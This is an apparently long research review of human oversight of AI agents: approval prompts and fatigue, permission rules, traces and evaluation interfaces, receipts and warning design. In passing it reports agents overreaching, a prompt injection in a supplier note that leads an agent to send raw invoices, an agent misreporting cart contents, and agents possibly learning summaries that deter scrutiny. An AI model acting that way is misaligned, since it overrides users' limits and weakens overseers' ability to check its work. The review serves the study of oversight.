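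## What do people do when an agent asks for approval?

An approval prompt avoids two weaknesses of a receipt. It appears before the agent acts, when the user can still change the date on a plane ticket, for example, and the user can't miss it because the agent waits for an answer. But answering takes one click, and the user usually has to click "allow" to get the work finished.

### What a 93% approval rate means

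Most of the field data come from Anthropic. Claude Code normally asked users before running a command or changing a file until August 2026, when the company began making an automated reviewer the default on most plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a rate of 97% and cites this as a sign that many users click by reflex.

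An approval rate alone doesn't show how well an overseer catches bad requests. If 95% of an agent's requests are acceptable, a perfect overseer approves 95% of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them bad, and two overseers each approve 930, or 93%. One refuses all 50 bad requests and 20 good ones. The other refuses 70 good requests and approves all 50 bad ones. Their hit rates, meaning the share of bad requests they refuse, are 100% and zero.

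A very high approval rate does put a ceiling on the hit rate, because an overseer can't stop more bad requests than they refuse in total:

hit rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / share of requests that are bad

An overseer who approves 97% of requests refuses 30 in every 1,000. If 50 of those 1,000 were bad, the overseer could have stopped at most 60% of them, but if only 10 were bad, the overseer could have stopped them all. Anthropic doesn't report the share of requests that were bad, so we can't calculate the largest share of bad requests that overseers could have stopped.

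The company also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, which shows that they don't approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they want to improve it, and a plan probably needs improving more often than a single command needs blocking.

Many requests never reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

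Experienced users rely on prompts less. Blockchain News, reporting on Anthropic's earlier study, writes that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose above 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a sensible use of their attention. Anthropic describes the change as a steady build-up of trust, but adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have eventually changed a setting they never liked. The extra interruptions don't show better oversight, because someone who no longer gets prompts has to interrupt to refuse anything.

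### One dangerous command

The easiest way to measure a hit rate is to plant a request that researchers know is bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

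The decline may reflect habituation, but each tester saw just one dangerous command, so it comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, on projects that weren't theirs. In Schechter's bank experiment, people using their own accounts were much more likely to heed a full-page warning than people playing a role, and developers might likewise be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing the prompts, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. The result is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch one at work.

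### An assistant that overreached

The most informative experiment on approval by ordinary users is Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The participants were 113 people in the US who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and tidying up after the trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

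- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

One group approved or refused every action. The second group decided only on actions that an AI model had already reviewed and not cleared. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Prompts in all three groups described the action in the same plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

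| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

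The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the prompts appeared, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even if the software had blocked those 15, only 46% of the group's overreach would have been stopped.

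People seem to want agents to ask before acting, but they may still approve requests that overreach. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can send email and change files. The students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor, with an average rating of 4.65 out of 5. Some regretted that it had acted without a preview even when they rated the result a success. In Yan's study, both actions that touched private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the tasks. Instead, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests.

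It's less clear why people with rules approved more of the prompts they saw. The most cautious people had chosen "never" and got no prompts about those actions, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

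In the group with the model, the model sent participants all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones, so 70% of their prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% in the group asked to approve every action. The model's group still blocked slightly less, which suggests that more relevant prompts didn't lead people to read more carefully. However, the prompts didn't explain why the model had flagged an action, and a good explanation might have helped.

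The group asked to approve every action did reasonably well. Its participants allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they could clearly tell necessary actions from overreach. Some of their mistakes were debatable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport, which many people would probably welcome. Without that action, the group's blocking rate for overreach rises to about 68%. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but someone offered cheap travel insurance may decide they want it. Preferences don't explain all the approvals, though. Before the day began, participants had answered questions about similar actions, and those in the group with rules later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that matched something they had said the assistant should never do.

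Nothing real was at stake, the day took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Overreach is probably much rarer in ordinary use, which would give people less reason to look for it. Four broad rules may have been too crude, since "never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, without those people. The experiment compares three whole systems, so it doesn't show that writing rules alone makes people careless.

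Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, and the group with rules did not differ reliably from the other two on any rating. A company that tested these designs by asking users how they felt would have found little difference between them.

### Prompts that show a command and hide its effect

Unlike Yan's participants, programmers often don't know what they are approving. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action; some reports involved both.

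The uninformative prompts displayed commands without showing what the commands would do. For example, a request to run a project's setup script is one short line, but the script can contain anything. In another example, a user asks the programming agent Codex to replace one word in a file, and the approval prompt shows a dense line of shell code that checks for the file, edits it and searches the result. The user can answer "yes, and don't ask again" for that editing command. Someone who chooses this answer because the edit is harmless also approves later edits that may not be.

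People mostly report agents when something has gone wrong, and users who refuse a bad command have less reason to post, so the study can't show how often approval prompts work. The reports do show how prompts fail. They suggest that some users who look careless had no practical way to tell that what they approved was unsafe, because reading the setup script would take far longer than the few seconds they seem expected to spend on a prompt.

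Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another, with three hours to deliver some code, didn't plan to read any of it.

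The same people did look harder at riskier requests. When a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% said they did so, and 63.6% did when a request was unexpected. This is sensible when attention is limited, but it only works if the prompt shows the risk, and a setup script looks routine. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read. Even so, between 34% and 54% admitted to skimming, approving by default, or both. The exact share is unclear because respondents could pick several answers.

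Of the programmers, 57.9% also asked for persistent information or audit logs, which are something like receipts. But 42.1% said they sometimes skipped an agent's written reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much information.

### Settings that don't settle the matter

A careful user can still lose control if the product doesn't strictly enforce their settings. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. None of the proposed systems fully achieved all three qualities they looked for: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control.

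In one test, Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for an email tool. Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's technical log marked the call as needing no approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. They worked from the outside, on products that change quickly, so these faults may be gone. But a user who believes the agent always asks will assume nothing has happened when no prompt appears.

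### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Approving hundreds of requests may also make people worse at judging them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because when a machine does the work and people only approve it, they lose the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task that oversight requires. The paper takes this idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the emergencies in which they have to take over.

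The evidence for short-term fatigue is fairly good, and includes the planted command and the programmers' own accounts. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, on people using chatbots, and on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite interviews with experienced developers who took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described. None of these studies tracked people overseeing agents for months to see whether they caught fewer errors.

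It also doesn't separate overseeing an agent from delegating to one. A programmer who stops writing code may lose some skill, but one who reviews the agent's code every day probably loses less than one who never looks at it. If so, most of the loss comes from delegating, and oversight reduces it.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that approvals could become even less informative if companies train agents on them. A tired overseer approves whatever is easiest to read, so the agents could learn to write confident, simple summaries that discourage scrutiny. They don't show that this has happened.

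Asking for approval more often can reduce safety through fatigue alone, according to a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which did not test this on people. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, suppose software flags 58 actions, including eight of the wrong ones. A fresh overseer who refuses 80% of those eight stops 6.4 wrong actions on average. An overseer who is asked to approve all 1,000 sees all 10 wrong ones, but must refuse at least 64% of them to do as well, despite the fatigue of reviewing hundreds of harmless prompts.

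### Putting evidence beside the prompt

An agent's pending action has no receipt yet, because the signer's software can only record what has already happened. A designer can accompany the approval prompt with evidence about earlier steps, the exact details of the request, or a badge for a check the request has passed.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted and the file has an ordinary name, so only the file's history shows that anything is wrong.

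Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The fullest prompt added a sentence about the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The volunteers had to decide for themselves whether this broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
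|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Evidence seems to have helped a good deal. From the first version to the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points and approvals of good ones by only six, so people weren't just refusing more of everything. The benefit of the final step is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate is a fall of 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and unpaid volunteers who know they are judging requests may read more than a programmer with a deadline. The fullest version took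 an extra 17 seconds per prompt, which would add nearly an hour a day at 200 prompts.

Receipts could supply some of this evidence. In the invoice example, a signed record of each earlier step would show where the file came from without relying on the agent's account. But the volunteers in the experiment could read the log, and they would learn nothing from a receipt containing only hashes. They also saw the user's original instructions, which ordinary receipts leave out. The experiment added the instructions and the log together, so its results don't show which of them helped.

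A programmer who clicks through approval prompts without reading them won't read a receipt either, and one who has turned the prompts off won't see a receipt shown alongside them. A receipt could prove exactly which setup script an agent ran, but a programmer asked to approve an opaque script needs to know beforehand what it will do. Receipts are more promising where a product skips a prompt that the user expected. A record of who or what approved each action would reveal the skipped prompt, provided that the user's own device signed the human approvals. If the operator's software signed them, it could record its own approvals as the user's.

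A badge is the riskier addition. All seven overreach actions in Yan's experiment could have earned one, because the insurance seller could be genuine, the price correct and the record intact. Participants asked to approve each action let through about 40% of the overreach, and a green tick might have raised that share by reassuring them, much as the padlock made people more willing to order from an unfamiliar shop. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested a badge, so the size of any effect is unknown.

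If a badge halved every kind of refusal in that group, each person would refuse about 0.3 fewer necessary actions over the day and approve about two more unrequested ones. They would also get through the prompts faster and probably rate the assistant more highly.

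## Does showing evidence of an agent's work help people find its mistakes?

Someone who lets an agent work alone can still review the result afterwards. This is too late to prevent irreversible actions, but a reviewer can spend minutes on a job, while people usually spend only seconds on an approval prompt. The agent's closing message leaves out most of what the agent did, so many products also show a trace, a step-by-step record of its work.

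### Errors that people missed in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace lists the plan, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

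In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, or try again. The person and the agent together still got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

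Most of the errors were small, but they changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

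The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A receipt could help in a case like this because a signed reply from the restaurant's website would have listed two items, though someone would still have had to compare it with the order.

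Some participants noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another got five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". The second decision may have been reasonable, since the person who wanted the recipes can decide how many are enough.

### Steps, sources and assumptions

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary in the second study. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a short text that explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished jobs and could always consult the full trace.

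| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The list did best, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgements. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the errors in one set may have been easier to find. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. People also worked harder with the list, spending longer on it and going back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations.

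Still, the participants' explanations suggest why a list of assumptions might help more than a record of steps. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

An agent that opens the aquarium's website, finds the ticket page, reads the prices and calculates the total has followed a reasonable process, even if it guessed one of the prices. To find that error in a record of steps, a reviewer has to work out which choices the agent didn't mention and what else it could have chosen. A listed assumption such as "assumes the family doesn't live in Washington" saves the reviewer this work, because the user knows at once whether it is true. The list also showed what the agent had failed to find, which one participant gave as the main reason for ranking it first.

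Receipts record steps, so they are closer to the flowchart. If the agent that bought the wrong plane ticket had listed its assumptions, the line "assumes a non-refundable fare is acceptable" would have exposed part of the mistake immediately.

But a list can contain only the assumptions that someone has recognised. An agent that misread the 14th as the 15th would have no reason to list the date as an assumption. The researchers also wrote these lists by hand, so it is still unclear how well software can write them.

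### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant text and screenshots, and each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

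The interface took its marks from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. These ticks were therefore much like the badges an operator might display based on its agent's reports.

The researchers give their results as effect sizes, using a measure called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a small reduction because small samples exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, when participants missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. The typical spread was about 1.34, so

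g = 0.96 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.85

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The small gain in correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from finding more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a hit rate of 54%. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, so the false-alarm rate fell from 8% to zero. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface.

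But a study of only twelve people can't establish much. The plausible range for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no effect, and the range for confidence runs from about zero to 1.88. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

The tie at 13 of 24 is also weak evidence. Even if the judgements were independent, it would be compatible with a true change of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. A study would need about 140 independent judgements of wrong answers with each interface to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 70%. The participants could also use a browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

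Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks added to the false confidence, but they didn't test the interface without them. One participant complained that with a check mark the system "just seems like it's 100% confident". Participants often checked the parts they could easily be sure about, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Citations that few people looked at

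Those ticks at least reflected the agent's own account, but *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) also tested citations that were unrelated to the answer. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions on any topic and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers without citations. Others saw one or five small reference numbers after each answer, and hovering over a number showed a web address. For some of these people the addresses were relevant to the answer, and for the rest they were random, taken from other participants' questions.

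Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. They conclude that even random citations increased trust. But they tested this directly only on answers whose citations people had checked, and for those answers trust was no higher with random citations than with none.

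The comparison between random and relevant citations is also limited, because the two looked identical until someone moved the mouse to a number. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other 90%, nobody could have known whether the citations were relevant, so any trust they added came from the mere presence of a number. The gap between random and relevant citations may be largely a chance difference between the groups. The analysis overstates the reliability of such differences by treating ten ratings from one person as independent. The same problem affects the overall gain from citations, so the experiment suggests, but does not firmly establish, that a sign of evidence can raise trust even when people don't check it.

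People who displayed a citation's web address trusted the answer less, though the researchers didn't measure whether anyone opened the page. Doubts about the answer may have led people to look, or the address may have disappointed them. After people had seen a random address, their ratings of the chatbot's next three answers didn't fall significantly. This suggests that finding one random citation may have done little to make them suspicious of the next.

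A gain of 0.4 on a ten-point scale is small, and a trust rating doesn't show what someone would do about a payment. But the gain is in the same direction as the padlock survey's result.

A product can also require people to approve an agent's work without getting them to check it. Islam, Sami and colleagues built a system that helps researchers survey the academic literature and makes them approve its output at several stages (*Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, 2026). After a short trial, 22 of 63 users (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They might be more careful with a literature review that had their name on it, but they could also become less careful over time.

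Even people who check may not check well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while getting information from a chatbot, but still accepted wrong answers. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

A reviewer usually sees the agent's result before the evidence, which may affect what they look for. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, with two possible answers per question. The participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

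After doing the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in a wrong answer may trust the answer more. The effect also appeared in a group that earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

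The participants were somewhat critical of GPT-4's answer, since their confidence in it rose less over the whole task when it was wrong. But they did no better than GPT-4 alone. The half who also had a list of research questions, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer, scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen one, although two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer held good researchers back, but that possibility is worth testing.

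An earlier experiment by the same team suggests a partial remedy. 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, about similar problems, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. It fits the idea behind the list of assumptions, because both methods show the reviewer an alternative to what the AI chose, while a trace or a set of receipts mostly shows the path the agent took.

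### When checking is easier than doing the task

Evidence has helped people catch an agent's mistakes in some experiments. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see a file's history. One explanation is that people decide whether to accept an AI's answer partly by how much effort it would take to check, so evidence helps when it makes checking easy enough.

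*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, after a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

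People who saw the AI's drawn path accepted fewer wrong exits in large mazes (50 squares on each side), but the path made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. Solving a large maze takes a long time, while following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker. The benefit was smaller when the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

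This evidence was useful because the wall made a wrong path look different from a right one, so anyone could spot a mistake without solving the maze. A receipt for the wrong plane ticket is as valid as a receipt for the right one, so its validity doesn't reveal the mistake.

Later experiments mostly fit this account. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people who worked with data in their jobs to rate ten claims about visitors to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong.

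| Evidence beside the claim | Average rating of right claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Computer code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps of the analysis, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without evidence, people found the wrong claims slightly more believable than the right ones. Seeing the code helped them spot the errors, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners or had never programmed. The code's output alone may have been enough to reveal some errors, such as a claim that a ratio was over 2,000 when the correct figure was 1,844.

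Showing the steps helped much more, but each error was already marked in red, so people only had to accept a correct verdict. No group saw the steps without the red marks, so it isn't clear how many errors people would have found on their own.

In a companion experiment with another 90 people, every claim was correct. The average rating was 0.93 without evidence, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the steps. The people who saw code were right to believe the claims, but many probably couldn't follow the code well, so code with a subtle error might have reassured them almost as much.

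Evidence that is easy to read isn't enough if it looks equally convincing for right and wrong answers, as AI-written explanations often do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they had sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers against a document relied on the AI more when they also had an AI-written explanation. Another aid in the same study lowered their reliance but tended to make them reject good answers.

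The evidence also has to be independent of the work it supports. Programmers often judge an agent's code by whether it passes tests. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an AI wrote both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and the programmer has to check them as well. People may not account for this. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people were observed checking claims in a news article, and their trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed. That is sensible if the tools would make different mistakes, but less so if they all depend on the same model.

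Longer jobs take more effort to check, while approving the result still takes one click. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programmers who review agents' code. It warns that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods, whose jobs are much larger than a 50-by-50 maze.

### No published trial of receipts or badges

Nobody seems to have tested whether signed receipts or verified badges help overseers stop an agent's wrong actions. A search of research preprints posted since June 2025 found designs for such systems, including Figuera's, but no trial with overseers. A company may have run a trial privately or published one elsewhere.

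Such a trial would need to include wrong actions with valid receipts, like the plane ticket, because in these cases a receipt could do harm by reassuring people. It would also need to compare signed receipts with an unsigned record of the same facts. If nobody has altered the record, overseers should find the same errors with or without the signature. Any difference in what they approve would come from how the signature makes them feel about the record.

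## Which designs have made people act more safely?

Other designs have left the decision with a person and measurably improved it, and they are the best available guide to how a receipt might do the same. They were mostly tested on fake websites, phishing emails and software installation, so their relevance to agents is inferred. Most worked by changing which choice was easiest or what people had to do before continuing, and few worked by teaching people about security.

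### Interruption and a safe default

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared warnings that interrupted people with one that barely did. They invited 60 people to what they described as a shopping study. The participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and something cheap from eBay. After each purchase they checked their email, where most found a fake message from the same shop saying that the order would be cancelled unless they followed a link.

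| What the browser showed at the fake site | Participants | Entered their details at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: a warning over a dimmed page | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer: a full-page warning | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer: a small pop-up with no choices | 10 | 9 |
| No warning | 10 | 9 |

The pop-up took up to five seconds to appear, and any keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people who should have seen it missed it at least once because they were typing. An agent's user could easily miss a red mark in the same way while typing the next instruction.

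The two full-page warnings also had very different results. Half of the people who saw Internet Explorer's warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those who saw Firefox's. Several of the Internet Explorer users said they always ignored the warning, which looked like the browser's certificate warning, often a false alarm. The participants had chosen their own browsers, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but they were similar in age and internet use.

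The warnings protected people who didn't understand what was happening. Of those who heeded a warning and left, 32% thought their orders would be cancelled, so they still believed the email. Of 25 participants asked where the links had come from, only three realised that the sender had nothing to do with the shops.

An interruption can also prompt people to look at evidence. Eleven of the 20 Firefox users re-examined the web address or the email after seeing the warning. Just after a warning may be a good time to offer a receipt, because the overseer has a reason to open it. But four Internet Explorer users checked such clues and drew the wrong conclusion. One decided that an address containing "amazonaccounts" was genuine.

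Google's redesign of Chrome's certificate warning shows the difference between understanding and behaviour more clearly. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes two changes. The first replaced a technical explanation with a plain one, which said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit cards. The second replaced two equally prominent choices with a bright blue button for leaving and a link for continuing that was hidden behind the word "Advanced".

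The new text hardly helped people understand the threat. In a survey, 49.2% of those who read it correctly answered that ignoring the warning might let a hacker read their email, rather than infect their computer with malware. This was higher than the 37.7% for the old text, but no better than chance. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% of people correctly picked bank statements as the information at risk, whichever text they read.

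The layout had a large effect on what people did. In a month-long experiment with users of Chrome's test versions, people turned back at 30.9% of the old warnings. The new text in the old layout raised this to 32.1%, and the new text in the new layout raised it to 58.3%. When Google released the new version to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Anyone who continued past the new warning had to click one extra time. Most users saw at most one of these warnings a month, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last if people saw hundreds of prompts a day.

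It also doesn't show that people made better decisions. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks. False alarms are common, so much of the extra caution probably kept people away from harmless sites, though it may also have helped them avoid more real attacks.

The equivalent for an agent is a prompt with a prominent "refuse" button and an "allow" option that takes a second click. Suppose this raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, as in Chrome, for both right and wrong actions. An overseer reviewing 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, would stop about three more wrong actions but also refuse about 270 more right ones. An overseer who saw only nine alerts, eight of them about wrong actions, would stop about two more wrong actions and refuse at most one more right one. A safe default therefore suits an alert about a failed check much better than a routine prompt.

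Design can change people's behaviour without improving their understanding, which is mostly good for receipts. A failed check can protect people who don't know what a signature is, as long as the software interrupts them and makes the safe choice the default. But a designer can use the same technique to encourage approval, with a green tick and a bright "allow" button, and an accurate explanation in small print probably wouldn't counteract that effect.

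### Making people look at the part that matters

Another problem is that people who see repeated prompts stop noticing when the supplier or the amount changes. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways of drawing attention to one important line. Some designs only highlighted the line, while others disabled the risky button until the person had waited or interacted with the text.

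In one experiment, people thought they were reviewing online games. The third game was on a site that the researchers secretly ran, and it appeared to need a Microsoft plug-in. 2,277 people reached an installation message that named the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

Most of the same designs appeared in the experiment where few people noticed a change in a repeated dialog box. The 872 participants dismissed the box repeatedly for two and a half minutes, or about 22 times with the slower designs, before it displayed a line instructing them to press "No" to finish early.

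| Design | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real one | Noticed the changed line at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 39% | 37% | 14% |
| Yellow-on-black text | 61% | 35% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a short wait | 69% | 40% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the text | 64% | 44% | 58% |
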